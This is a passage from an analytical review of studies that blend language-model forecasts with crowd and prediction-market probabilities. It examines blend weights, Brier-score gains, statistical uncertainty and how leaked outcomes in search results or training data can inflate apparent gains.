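Two restricted versions are also common. One forces b₁ and b₂ to sum to one, which makes the regression an ordinary blend plus a constant. The other sets b₁ to one, so the regression predicts the crowd's errors from the model's forecast. Both can give misleading results when the crowd is miscalibrated.

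Suppose an overconfident crowd says 0.9 about events with a chance of 0.8 and, equally often, 0.1 about events with a chance of 0.2. One useless model says 0.4 or 0.6 at random. Another repeats the crowd's number and randomly adds or subtracts 0.1. With unlimited data, the three regressions give these useless models the following weights:

| Regression | Random 0.4 or 0.6 | Noisy copy of the crowd |
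|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | 0 |
| Weights sum to one | 0.24 | 0 |
| Crowd's weight fixed at one | 0 | −0.24 |

Only the unrestricted regression gives both of them zero weight. When the weights must sum to one, the regression can make the crowd forecast less extreme only by putting weight on the other forecast, so random numbers near 0.5 get almost a quarter of the total weight. Clements and Harvey found the same kind of failure in simulations with forecasts that use their information poorly, and they recommend the unrestricted version. Alur and colleagues forced the weights to sum to one in their regression on market prices, so some of the weight on their system could reflect miscalibrated prices.

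Clements and Harvey also compared a human crowd with a statistical model. The crowd was the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members give probabilities that US output will decline. The model used only the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. For the next quarter, each forecast added information to the other. For four quarters ahead, the model added information to the survey average, but the survey average added nothing detectable to the model. A very simple model can therefore improve on a crowd of professionals if it makes better use of one good indicator.

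A straight line is a crude way to recalibrate probabilities near 0 and 1. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) instead uses the log-odds of both forecasts to predict whether there is a recession. One can also recalibrate the crowd forecast with a flexible curve before running the regression.

The test also needs a lot of data. Suppose the regression's errors have a variance of 0.11, and the part of the model's forecast that the crowd's forecast doesn't predict is typically 14 percentage points. Estimating b₂ with a standard error of 0.1 then takes about 550 independent questions. Several questions about the same election provide less information than the same number of independent questions, so Tiwari and colleagues grouped related questions when they calculated their confidence intervals.

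A positive b₂ rules out a pure copy of the crowd and, if the recalibration is good enough, a mere correction of the crowd's confidence. It does not rule out noise or leakage. The sum of the two slopes can help identify noise. In the coin example, both slopes are 0.75 and sum to 1.5 because the two people have separate evidence. If both forecasters had the same evidence and added random errors to a calibrated forecast, the slopes would sum to less than one. The sum is only weak evidence, though, because hedging also raises it and exaggeration also lowers it.

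### Hidden crowd forecasts and matched times

It is a good idea to hide the crowd's number from the model, because the model's score then reflects its own forecasting, and its forecast is less likely to lose useful differences from the crowd's. When Tiwari and colleagues revealed the existing forecast to their models, the best possible gain from combining the two fell by about half. Moving every forecast towards the crowd by the same proportion can't explain this loss, because a larger weight on the model's forecast would have undone it. Hiding the number isn't strictly necessary to show that a blend works, though, because a forecast copied from the crowd would get no weight anyway.

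The crowd forecast is harder to hide from a model that can search the web. Alur and colleagues blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets, but a search could still return a news article that quotes the odds.

Matching the dates of the two forecasts can also be difficult. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares language models without search with prices on the prediction market Manifold, and one of its comparisons uses the last price before each model's training data ends. If nobody had placed a bet by then, it uses the market's starting probability, which is 0.5 unless the market's creator chose another number. This puts the two forecasts at the same date, but a starting probability is only one person's guess or a default setting, so improving on it doesn't show that a model has improved on a crowd forecast.

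The test is harder for a model when the crowd has more recent news. In the main test by Tiwari and colleagues, the models had no search and their training data officially ended at least 31 days before the forecast date, so the crowd had at least a month of extra news. If no outcomes leaked into the training data, the gain must have come from something other than recent events, such as better use of base rates or noise canceling out. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out a leak.

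Even a little leakage matters because the gains from blending are small. Alur and colleagues used a language model to flag search results that revealed later information, and checked 502 of its decisions by hand. They estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked such information. Removing the flagged results changed their system's score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 0.5 on every question with at least five flags brought the score to 0.1166.

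These changes are negligible for a system's own score, but they matter for a blend, which may beat the crowd by only two or three thousandths. Suppose the outcome leaks on 2% of questions, and on those questions the crowd forecast is 0.5 and the model gives the correct answer with certainty. If the model has a weight of 0.2, the blend gives the correct outcome a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5, and its score on those questions improves from 0.25 to 0.16. Averaged over all questions, this is a gain of 0.0018, most of the 0.0023 that Tiwari and colleagues found on market and platform questions.

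## The 2024 Berkeley test on five forecasting platforms

Much of the later research on blends builds on a test that Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published in February 2024. On 914 questions, their GPT-4 system scored 0.179 and the crowd scored 0.149, where lower is better. A weighted average of four parts crowd to one part model scored 0.146, better than either. The gain over the crowd is only 0.003, or 2%, so how the researchers arrived at it matters a lot.

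### The questions and the forecasts

The researchers gathered about 50,000 questions from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, INFER, Polymarket and Manifold. They removed ill-defined or overly personal questions and market questions with little trading, and kept 5,516 yes-or-no questions. They used 3,762 of these to train models and 840 validation questions to choose prompts, settings and the weight given to the crowd forecast. Both sets had resolved before June 1, 2023. The remaining 914, the test questions, opened after that date.

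Polymarket and Manifold supplied 597 of the test questions, so the "crowd forecast" was a market price for about two thirds of the test set. Metaculus supplied 275 questions, Good Judgment Open 38 and INFER 4.

The system forecast each question on up to five dates, for a total of about 3,900 forecasts. The researchers averaged the scores across each question's dates, then across questions. A constant forecast of 0.37, roughly the share of questions that resolve Yes, scored 0.234, and the best model without news or extra training scored 0.208. The full system's score was about halfway between that model's and the crowd's.

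### What the scores imply about the blend

The blend identity implies that the system and the crowd typically differed by about 24 percentage points. The weighted average of their scores is 0.2 × 0.179 + 0.8 × 0.149 = 0.155, and the blend scored 0.009 less. That gap equals 0.16 times the mean squared difference between the two forecasts, which is therefore about 0.056, or roughly 0.24 squared.

The accuracy gap was 0.030, a little over half the disagreement. The best weight on the model was therefore about 0.23, so the weight of 0.2 achieved nearly all the possible gain. Equal weights would have scored about 0.150, roughly the same as the crowd alone.

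These figures are all calculated from scores rounded to three decimals. Given the rounding alone, the disagreement could be anywhere from 0.050 to 0.063, and the best weight anywhere from 0.20 to 0.26. An equally weighted average could have scored anywhere from 0.003 worse than the crowd to 0.001 better.

The researchers were somewhat lucky to choose such a good weight, because the validation questions were a poor guide. Those questions had resolved by the end of May 2023, and the newer of the two GPT-4 versions in the system had training data up to April 2023, so that data may have included many of the answers. When the researchers tested this version's recall on training and validation questions, with "I don't know" as an option, it got 39% of the politics questions and 23% of the sports questions right. Leaked answers make a model look more accurate than it is, which tends to push its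 weight too high. The test is still fair in this respect, because the researchers fixed the weight in advance.

The test questions look less likely to overlap with the model's training data. Halawi and colleagues' list of models gives the same GPT-4 a cut-off of April 2023, and the model could not answer questions about that summer's events. One sentence in the conference version's appendix gives the cut-off as December 2023, which would put much of the test period inside the training data, but this is probably a mistake.

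### Whether 0.003 could be luck

The reported standard errors, 0.003 for the crowd's score and 0.002 for the blend's, are large relative to the gain of 0.003. They don't measure the uncertainty in that gain, because both scores depend on the same outcomes and subtracting one score from the other cancels most of the luck. Measuring it requires a paired standard error, calculated from the difference between blend and crowd on each question, which the researchers don't give.

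If the crowd's errors are about as large where the model disagrees with it as elsewhere, the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of roughly 2 × 0.2 × √(0.056 × 0.149), or 0.037. Over 914 independent questions, the standard error is about 0.0012. The gain is then about two and a half standard errors, which would be fairly good evidence. But several questions may concern the same event, which would make the true standard error larger, and because of rounding, the gain could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.004.

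The researchers acknowledge that their standard errors assume independent data and are probably too small. The crowd was on the right side of 50% in 77.0% of cases, with a reported standard error of 0.7 percentage points. That would be correct for about 3,600 independent forecasts, so the calculation seems to treat every date as a separate test. If the forecasts on a question are all right or all wrong together, the standard error is 1.4 points, twice the reported figure.

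The February version also has two inconsistencies. A caption gives the crowd's score as 0.146 instead of 0.149, which would mean the blend did no better than the crowd. For questions on which the crowd was unsure, the blend's score is 0.237 in the text but 0.233 in the table. Both look like copying errors, because 0.146 is the blend's overall score and 0.237 is its score on another subset. In the conference version, Halawi and colleagues removed the 0.146 and gave 0.233 in both places.

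### Where the model helped most

On the validation questions, the system did best relative to the crowd when the crowd's forecast was between 0.3 and 0.7, on the first three forecast dates, and when it found at least five relevant articles. The researchers then checked these conditions on the test questions:

| Test forecasts | Model | Crowd | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
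| Crowd between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
| First three dates | 0.186 | 0.162 | 0.159 |
| Five or more articles | 0.175 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.237 |

Most of the model's advantage over the crowd disappeared on the test questions. When the crowd was unsure, the model's lead fell from 0.047 on the validation questions to 0.002 on the test questions. It had also led on early dates and with many articles, but on the test questions it trailed by 0.024 and 0.033, respectively. Leaked answers may explain part of the drop, and some of it is usual when researchers pick the most favourable conditions after seeing the results.

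The blend still beat the crowd in every row, and by the most where the crowd was unsure. This is expected, because the model and the crowd were about equally accurate on those questions, so the best weight was close to one half. But the crowd was also easy to beat there, since its Brier scores of 0.240 and 0.247 were barely better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. If 38% of these questions resolved Yes, as in the test set as a whole, a constant forecast of 0.38 would have scored 0.236, better than both the model and the crowd. Part of the gain on these questions could therefore come simply from the model leaning towards No.

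Halawi and colleagues write that they used equal weights for the subsets, but this seems inconsistent with the row for five or more articles. Equal weights would require a disagreement of 0.074 on those forecasts, which make up 84% of the total. Those forecasts alone would then contribute 0.062 to the overall disagreement, more than the 0.056 that the full set implies. Four-to-one weights would require a disagreement of only 0.054, which fits much better.

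The researchers also claim that the system alone beat the crowd "significantly" when all three conditions held, by more than 1.5 standard errors, though the usual threshold for significance is about two. The subset covers only about 390 questions, most of them forecast on more than one date, and allowing for these repeated forecasts brings the lead closer to one standard error.

The accuracy gap also varied by platform. It was 0.019 on Manifold, 0.030 on Metaculus and 0.045 on Polymarket. If the disagreement was 0.056 on all three, the best weights on the model were about 0.33, 0.23 and 0.10, respectively. A weight of 0.2 would then have improved on Manifold's prices by about 0.005 but not improved on Polymarket's. A gain across several platforms combined may therefore not hold on each one. The four-to-one weighting later failed in a test against market prices.

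A single weight also stays the same however many people have forecast a question. In response to a forum post by Halawi and colleagues, a reader who had worked on combining human and machine forecasts suggested treating the model as one exceptionally skilled member of the crowd, so that its weight falls as more people join. This fits the later finding by Tiwari and colleagues that models add less to large crowds.

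### Hedging

The system rarely gave very low probabilities. One test question was whether Kevin McCarthy, who had just lost the speakership, would resign from the US House of Representatives by November 30, 2023. On the last day, the system had articles published that day stating that he had made no announcement. It gave a 20% probability that he would resign, while the crowd gave 1%. McCarthy did not resign by the deadline.

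Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training makes language models hedge. A forum reader suggested a failure of reasoning instead, in which the system didn't grasp that time had almost run out. The researchers called this a good point but warned against drawing strong conclusions from their examples, which they had picked by hand. The reader also asked whether the system and the crowd disagreed about direction or mainly differed in calibration. The researchers said both, but attributed more of the difference to the models' reluctance to give extreme probabilities, such as those below 5%, even when the evidence supports them.

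Another reader asked whether the researchers had tried extremizing the system's forecasts. They had not, but they argued that averaging with the crowd "essentially does the extremizing" for probabilities below 10%. Averaging does move the system's forecasts toward zero, but it moves the crowd's away from it. On the McCarthy question, the blend is 4.8%, much better than the system's 20% but worse than the crowd's 1%. The system's hedging therefore makes it harder for the blend to improve on a confident crowd that is right, and the blend has to make up for this on other questions.

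The team's calibration plots show that events happened about as often as the crowd's probabilities implied. This suggests that the gain did not come from the model's caution correcting an overconfident crowd, but the team did not test the blend against a recalibrated crowd.

The same reader pointed out that some platforms score people according to how long each forecast stands, while the Berkeley team gave all dates equal weight. Halawi and colleagues replied that giving later dates more weight should narrow the gap between the system and the crowd. By their own scores, however, the gap was 0.024 on the first three dates and 0.030 overall. It must therefore have been larger on later dates, so giving those dates more weight would widen it.

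### What news search and fine-tuning added

The researchers also tested versions of the system with parts removed. The table gives their scores, again with the crowd forecast weighted four times as heavily as the model's, and the disagreement calculated from the rounded scores.

| System | Alone | Blend | Implied disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.179 | 0.146 | 0.056 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4 only | 0.182 | 0.146 | 0.060 |
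| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only | 0.183 | 0.146 | 0.061 |
| Untuned GPT-4 with news | 0.186 | 0.148 | 0.053 |
| Untuned GPT-4 without news | 0.206 | 0.150 | 0.065 |

The untuned model's forecasts without news disagreed most with the crowd's and helped the least. Their blend with the crowd scored 0.150, no better than the crowd's 0.149, because the model's accuracy gap of 0.057 was nearly as large as the disagreement. Even the best weight on the model, about 0.06, would have gained almost nothing. Tiwari and colleagues later found a gain from models that had no search, so models from 2024 or earlier may have lacked the information to help without news.

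News search narrowed the gap to 0.037 and improved the blend to 0.148, which beat the crowd by 0.001. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected examples, accounts for the other 0.002 of the gain. Differences this small are uncertain, but on the reported figures most of the gain depended on fine-tuning, which matters because the training data included the crowd's own forecasts.

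### How the crowd entered the training

The researchers had no large collection of good human reasoning to train on, and they worried that training directly on outcomes would harm calibration. So they used language models to produce the examples:

1. For each training question and forecast date, they collected two sets of articles. GPT-4 and another model, Claude 2.1, each reasoned about both sets with four different prompts, which gave 16 forecasts with written reasoning.
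2. They kept a forecast only if it had a better Brier score than the crowd's forecast, given how the question resolved.
3. They dropped it if it was more than 0.15 away from the crowd's.
4. They replaced its probability with the average of the model's and the crowd's. The new model then learned to produce the reasoning followed by this average.

Suppose the crowd gave 0.60 and the event happened. A forecast of 0.50 is rejected because it is less accurate than the crowd's, and one of 0.90 is rejected because it is too far from the crowd's. A forecast of 0.70 is kept, and the target becomes 0.65, halfway between the two. Every target is within 0.075 of the crowd's forecast and closer to the outcome. The model therefore learned to give probabilities close to the crowd's, with small adjustments selected using the known outcomes.

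That adjustment could make a model overconfident. If the crowd gives 0.80 to events that happen 80% of the time, and the surviving forecasts are always 0.10 away from the crowd's, the targets are 0.85 when the event happens and 0.75 when it doesn't. Across all these events, the targets average 0.83, slightly more extreme than the correct 0.80. The 0.15 limit and the averaging keep this effect small.

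The researchers kept 13,253 of 73,632 pieces of reasoning. They trained GPT-3.5 on all of those they kept but, for budget reasons, trained an older version of GPT-4 on only the 6,000 most recent. The tuned GPT-4 had training data only up to September 2021, yet it scored better than the untuned newer version.

This training may have taught the model the crowd's habits, such as how far to move a probability after a certain kind of news. That would tend to make its errors more like the crowd's and reduce the benefit of blending. The model cannot have copied the crowd's forecasts on the test questions, since it learned only from questions that resolved before those opened.

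The scores show no sign of such a reduction. The implied disagreement was 0.053 without fine-tuning and 0.056 to 0.061 with it, a difference well within the rounding error. Accuracy did change. Moving the untuned model's forecasts a fixed proportion of the way towards the crowd's would not have produced this result, because the best possible gain would have stayed at about 0.001. When the tuned model differed from the crowd, it seems to have been closer to the outcome more often than the untuned model, although rounding leaves some doubt. Its skill may still come partly from people, since it learned from how earlier crowds judged other questions.

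This ambiguity does not affect the untuned GPT-4 with news, which had no such training on crowd forecasts. But its gain of 0.001 is about one standard error by the rough estimate above, so this version of the test is the least conclusive.

### Training on prices or on outcomes

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, examined the effect of training a model on only one of the two signals. An outcome is noisy evidence of an event's probability. If an event with a one-in-six chance happens, the training rewards a forecast of 100% and penalizes the correct forecast of one in six.

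Levy first measured how this noise affects training, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. A small model was trained on either the true answers or random outcomes of 0 or 100. The answer set the percentage chance of getting 100, so an answer of 60 gave 100 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise. The model solved about 75% of the problems after training on true answers and about 65% after training on random outcomes. The second result was slightly below the 67.5% solved by a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

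Levy then trained small models on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, treating the current price as the correct answer. Each model received a short news summary and wrote 16 forecasts per question, and training made it more likely to produce forecasts like the ones closest to the price. After training, the forecasts of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were closer to market prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training. When he instead trained models on the outcomes of Manifold and Metaculus questions, they learned to answer 50% every time.

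The comparison is imperfect because the models that learned from outcomes had to look up old versions of Wikipedia articles instead of reading a news summary. In a later note, Levy also regrets using a training setting that can cause overconfidence, and believes it weakens his results on outcomes.

The main problem for blending is that he scored the successful models by how close they were to the price, so a perfect copy of the price would get the best possible score and still be useless in a blend.

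Levy used prices and outcomes separately, while the Berkeley team used both, selecting the reasoning by outcomes and limiting the target by the crowd's forecast. A single reward could also combine them, for instance by penalizing the squared distance between the forecast and the average of price and outcome. The best forecast under that rule is halfway between the model's estimate of the price and its estimate of the event's probability. That forecast would reflect the model's own information about the event at half strength, so it might need a larger weight in a blend than the 0.2 that suited the Berkeley system.

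## Tests against prediction-market prices

The Berkeley system trailed the crowd by the widest margin on Polymarket, where traders bet real money. Market prices should be hard to improve on, because anyone who spots a mistake can profit by trading on it. Later tests against such prices have had mixed results. A similar blend was 0.005 better than the price in one test and 0.003 worse in another.

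### The Bridgewater test

Alur and colleagues collected markets from one popular platform that resolved between April 2 and May 23, 2025, and kept those about politics, economics, finance or technology. They dropped markets that were open for less than a week or had fewer than 5,000 contracts traded, which left 322. Their system forecast each market on five dates, producing 1,610 forecasts. For markets open longer than three months, the dates were 1, 7, 30, 60 and 90 days before the end. They gave the system only the official closing date, so the choice of forecast dates could not reveal that a market was about to resolve early.

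The system scored 0.126, the market price 0.111 and their blend 0.106. The blend improved on the market price by about 4%, twice the Berkeley gain in relative terms.

The blend comes from a regression with no constant and two weights that must lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one. This gives the best weight from the blend identity, or 0 if that formula would give a negative weight. On these markets, the weight on the model was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. The interval for the weight on the price is given as 0.53 to 0.80, but since the weights sum to one, a lower limit of 0.12 for the model implies an upper limit of 0.88 for the price. Either the 0.12 or the 0.80 is probably a typing error.

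The score of 0.106 is a leave-one-out estimate. The researchers set aside one forecast, fitted the weight to the other 1,609, applied it to the one they had set aside, and repeated this for every forecast.

This test is not entirely fair when five forecasts come from the same market. If the model correctly expected a surprising outcome on all five dates, four of those successes raise its weight before the weight is applied to the fifth. A stricter test would set aside all five forecasts together, and Alur and colleagues don't mention doing so. The difference is probably small, though. With 322 independent markets, estimating one weight raises the blend's error on new questions by about 0.106/322, or 0.0003, and lowers it by about the same amount on the questions used for the estimate. The total bias is about 0.0007, compared with a gain of nearly 0.005. The bias would be larger if many markets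 concerned the same event, such as several thresholds for one inflation figure. With effectively only 100 independent markets, it would be about 0.002.

The blend's gain doesn't depend on having tuned the weight to these markets, because weights fixed in advance would also have beaten the price's score of 0.1106. The reported scores and weight imply a mean squared difference of about 0.045 between the system's forecasts and the prices, so the two typically differed by about 21 percentage points. Given that difference, the blend would have scored about 0.1065 with the weight of 0.2 that Halawi and colleagues had chosen on much older questions, and about 0.107 with equal weights.

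The gain could still be partly luck. The interval around the weight is about as wide as expected from 322 independent markets, and more than twice as wide as expected from 1,610 independent forecasts, so it seems to allow for the repeated dates. The interval excludes zero, which is good evidence that some positive weight on the model would help. The size of the gain is less certain, because its standard error is about 0.0026 when each market is counted once. The true gain could be close to zero or as large as 0.01.

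It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from new information. The researchers did not recalibrate the price first, so some of the model's weight may only reflect miscalibrated prices. Their system extremizes its forecasts, which would help correct prices that are too close to 50%. An appendix reports a 77% "win rate" for the system against the market but does not define the term. If it is the share of forecasts on which the system was closer to the outcome, the system's wins must have been small and its less frequent losses large, which is the pattern more extreme forecasts would produce.

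### A weaker price on ForecastBench

On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, by contrast, the Bridgewater system scored better than the price (0.075 against 0.097). The leave-one-out blend scored 0.079, worse than the system alone. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price adds no signal to their system's forecasts.

Seventy-six questions are too few to support that conclusion. The weight on the price was 0.14, with an interval from 0 to 0.58, so the data are consistent with anything from ignoring the price to giving it more than half the weight. The best weight in hindsight would have improved the system's score by only about 0.0005, while estimating a weight from so few questions worsens it by about 0.001. The blend would probably have scored worse than the system alone even if the price contained a little extra information.

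The system may also have seen the market price before its forecasts were blended with it. It scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 when the researchers included the price in its prompt, and its score in the blending test was also 0.075. If the researchers blended that version, they counted the price twice.

These prices were also easier to beat than those of the liquid markets. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.074 on the same 76 questions, about the same as the system.

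### ForecastGym

The four-to-one weighting failed in a newer test with live news. In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) selected 150 questions from Kalshi and Polymarket in September 2026. Every two days, they saved what four search services returned for each open question, stopping before the event. Once the outcomes were known, four language models forecast the questions from these saved results. The models could not get later news through search, and all four had been released before collection began. The researchers also removed any search results that showed market prices, so the models did not see them.

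By the time of the analysis, 144 questions had settled. The table gives the scores on the last recorded date before each event and the average scores over all dates.

| Forecast | Last date | All dates |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 | 0.199 |
| Mean of four models | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| Equal blend of the two | 0.189 | 0.205 |
| Four parts price, one part models | 0.179 | 0.200 |

Both blends do worse than the price alone, and the blend identity explains why. On the last date, the average of the price's score and the models' is 0.1975, and the equal blend scored 0.189. The difference of 0.0085 is a quarter of the disagreement, so the disagreement is about 0.034. The four-to-one blend gives an estimate of 0.035. Both estimates are below the accuracy gap of 0.043, so no positive weight on the models would have helped. The best weight would have been about −0.12, which moves the price slightly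 away from the models' forecast. Over all dates, the gap and the disagreement are both about 0.025, so the best weight is close to zero.

With only 144 questions, these weights are very uncertain. The standard error of the best weight on the last date is about 0.19, even if the questions are independent. A true best weight of 0.2 is therefore compatible with this result, while Bridgewater's 0.33 is about two standard errors away. ForecastGym shows that the gain isn't reliable, but it can't rule out that models add information to a price.

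### Why the two tests differ

| Test | Accuracy gap | Implied disagreement | Best weight on model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater, liquid markets | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.33 |
| ForecastGym, last date | 0.043 | 0.035 | −0.12 |
| ForecastGym, all dates | 0.025 | 0.026 | about 0 |

Bridgewater's forecasts cover dates up to three months before a market ended, so the all-dates row is the fairer comparison. In ForecastGym, the models were further behind the market price in accuracy than Bridgewater's, and their forecasts differed less from it. Both differences reduce the value of blending the models' forecasts with the price.

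Tao and colleagues used quite different questions from the Bridgewater team. They wanted uncertain ones, so they dropped markets priced below 10% or above 90%. They also dropped markets that would close within two days or after more than two weeks, and kept at most one question per event. Of their 150 questions, 109 were about sports and culture, whereas the Bridgewater team excluded sports.

However, the number of sports questions does not explain the failure. On standard sports contracts, such as who wins a match, the models came within 0.004 of the price. These contracts make up more than half of the forecasts, so the gap on everything else must have been around 0.05. Blending would probably have looked worse on a version of ForecastGym without sports. On the sports contracts, a small weight on the models would have helped if the disagreement was at least just over 0.004, but the researchers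 don't report blends by type of question.

Differences in search are a more likely explanation. Bridgewater's models could follow up on what they found. In ForecastGym, a separate language model wrote up to four queries per date, with at most two follow-ups for each search service. The forecasting models then read the returned excerpts but could not look up anything missing from them.

Missing public information seems to have hurt the models' forecasts a lot. The researchers looked at the 111 forecasting dates, from 49 questions, on which the models trailed the market price by more than 0.1. They told Gemini 3.8 Flash the outcome and had it look for the fact that would have improved the forecast. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models never saw as to information they misread. On one question about an album's first-week sales, every search service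 returned projections of at most 46,000 units. The market gave a 99% chance that sales would exceed 50,000, and the album sold 61,000.

The models also made plain errors of reasoning. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All four models read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so the answer could be Yes only if exactly 226 did. Three still gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market price was 6%.

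Gemini's score ranged from 0.212 to 0.255 depending on the search service, a wider range than the one between the four models. About four in five of the web addresses appeared in only one service's results, so a system that searched all four services might have found more. Even with the best service, Gemini's score was 0.036 worse than the price's. GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the questions had resolved, scored 0.208 with the main search service. If its forecasts differed from the price by as much as the four-model mean did, the best blend of its forecasts and the price would have improved on the price's score by less than 0.0001.

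Improving calibration would have helped little either. Tao and colleagues found that the mean of the four models was about as well calibrated as the market price and spread its forecasts as widely, but was only about half as good at giving different probabilities to questions that turned out differently. The models lacked information about which events would happen, and adjusting their confidence would not supply it.

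### When models come closest to the price

Using one weight for all questions may be too crude. Lee and colleagues compared ten models with Kalshi prices at five points in each market's life and found that the models did best against the market early on. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score 17% lower than the market's just after opening, but 14% higher halfway through and 83% higher just before closing. The last figure looks worse than it is, because the market's score is usually very low by then, so a small absolute gap becomes a large percentage. Still, four models were ahead of the market at the start, and all ten were behind it just before closing.

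A plausible reason is that few people have traded in a new market, so its price does not yet reflect all the public news. ForecastGym shows a similar pattern, with the price's score improving from 0.215 when collection began to 0.176 on the last date, while the models' scores barely changed.

The models also did best when the price was between 40% and 60%. Seven of the ten beat the market there, and Claude's score was 30% lower than the market's. When Claude's forecast differed from a price in that range by more than 20 points, it beat the market 81% of the time, compared with only 20% for such disagreements when the price was below 10% or above 90%.

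As in the Berkeley test, though, a price near 50% is easy to beat if one outcome is more common. Only 27% of all the markets resolved Yes. If the uncertain markets resolved Yes at the same rate, a forecaster who always said 27% would have scored 0.197 on them, about 21% better than a price of 50%. GPT-5.2 was 22% better than the market. Some of the models' success may therefore come from a tendency to predict that things won't happen, which a trader could copy without reading any news.

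As noted earlier, the correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between the models' errors and the market's are little help in judging whether blending would work. In the same study, Claude differed from the price by more than 20 points on 303 of 750 forecasts, which alone puts the disagreement above 303/750 × 0.04, or 0.016. Claude's overall score was 6.8% higher than the market's, so the gap between their scores would exceed 0.016 only if the market had scored worse than about 0.24. That is very unlikely, since a constant forecast of 27% would have scored 0.197. By the blend identity, a small weight on Claude would almost certainly have improved on these prices in hindsight.

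Lee and colleagues did not test such a blend, but they suggest weights that depend on a market's age and price as future work. ForecastGym gives a reason not to expect too much from these weights, because a fixed blend failed there even though the selection rule had removed the lopsided markets on which models do worst.

### Fitted blends on live Polymarket questions

Halldórsson (2026) tried several ways to combine model forecasts with live prices in *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Six models forecast open Polymarket questions every day between July and September 2025. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, were small or old even then. Each received the same summary of up to 16 news articles.

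The simplest blend gave half the weight to the price and half to the average of the models' forecasts. The second gave the price the same weight as each model's forecast, or a seventh when all six models responded. The third was a logistic regression that predicted outcomes from the price and each model's forecast, with a separate coefficient for each.

None of the methods reliably forecast better than the market price. The regression matched the price in some cases but did not match it on new questions. This is unsurprising, because the regression had to estimate up to eight parameters, while a simple blend has one. The second blend would have needed very good models to work at all.

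However, the thesis used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which can miss an improvement in the average score. The test ranks the differences between two forecasters' scores by size and adds up the ranks in each forecaster's favour. In the earlier example of a crowd that says 0.9 for events of which 80% happen, a blend that says 0.8 has the better average Brier score. But over 100 such events, the blend scores slightly worse on the 80 that happen and much better on the 20 that don't, and the ranks add up to 3,240 in favour of the crowd and 1,810 in favour of the blend. A result in favour of the price on this test therefore doesn't prove that the price had the better average score.

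### Leakage as a rival explanation

The Delft and ForecastGym blends failed to beat the price. They used news that researchers collected while the questions were open, whereas the Bridgewater and Berkeley blends used searches for past news. Leakage could produce this pattern, although the systems and questions differed in many other ways. Tiwari and colleagues found a gain with models that had no search, which is a partial exception.

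As noted earlier, Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked. Most of the leaks they found came from updated pages, such as one with a live share price.

That estimate is probably too low. To check the language model that flagged leaks, the researchers examined 81 flagged results and 421 unflagged ones. They found 16 real leaks among the flagged results and 9 among the unflagged, and concluded that the model catches 16 out of 25 leaks, or 64%. But flagged results made up 16% of this sample and only 5% of all results, so the sample overstates the share of leaks the model catches. If 9 in 421 unflagged results leak, the full audit of 4,411 results missed about 89 leaks, not the researchers' estimate of 26. Adding the roughly 47 real leaks among the flagged results brings the total to about 3% of all results. This figure is rough because it depends on only nine unflagged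 leaks, but it implies that removing every flagged result may have removed only about a third of the leaks.

The bigger limitation is that the researchers ran their robustness checks on ForecastBench, while the blend's gain over a strong price comes from the liquid markets, which were vulnerable to leakage. When the researchers ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on those markets, it scored 0.1076, better than the price. They call this result a mirage because 17% of the model's news queries leaked later information, affecting 57% of the benchmark. They don't report the corresponding figures for o3, the OpenAI model in their main system.

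Tao and colleagues measured how badly date filters can fail. For 60 questions, they repeated two of the original searches after the outcome was known, with and without each service's filter for older pages. A language model then judged whether the results effectively revealed the answer.

| Search results | Outcome revealed, no filter | Outcome revealed, date filter | Gemini's score with filter |
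|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, recorded live | 10% | – | 0.224 |

The fourth service, Parallel, revealed the outcome for 90% of questions and had no suitable filter. The 10% rate for live results is mostly false alarms or information already public, such as a review score that had already passed the threshold. With Exa's filtered results, Gemini appeared far more accurate than any model or the market had been on live evidence. A researcher who blended those forecasts with the price would have found a very large but false gain.

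The 92% is not directly comparable with Bridgewater's 1.65%, because the first is a share of questions and the second is a share of search results. In ForecastGym, 17% to 27% of the filtered search results leaked. The two teams also defined leaks differently. ForecastGym counted any information from after the forecast date, while Bridgewater's instructions asked for clear evidence that the forecaster knew the outcome, which excludes later news that only made the outcome more likely. Final sports scores, which are common in ForecastGym, are also particularly easy to leak.

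The early advantage that Lee and colleagues found could also come partly from leakage, since they relied on date filters and more later news can leak early in a market's life. Search helped their models most on economic data and sports, where an updated page often contains the answer as a number. Those were also the two categories in which Claude beat the market. But leaked search results cannot explain why GPT-5.2, just after markets opened, beat the market by 12.5% without search and by only 8.5% with it.

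Outcomes can also leak through training. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* tested 15 models without search on Manifold questions. On a set that included questions resolved before some models' training data ended, the average forecast of the small models scored 35.8% worse than that of the large ones. On questions that resolved after every model's cut-off, the difference was 8.9%. Most of the large models had later cut-offs, so much of their apparent skill was probably memory. Such leakage is unlikely to have affected the Bridgewater system's forecasts on liquid markets. The Bridgewater researchers give two different training cut-offs for o3, October 2023 and May 2024, but both are well before the first forecast date in January 2025.

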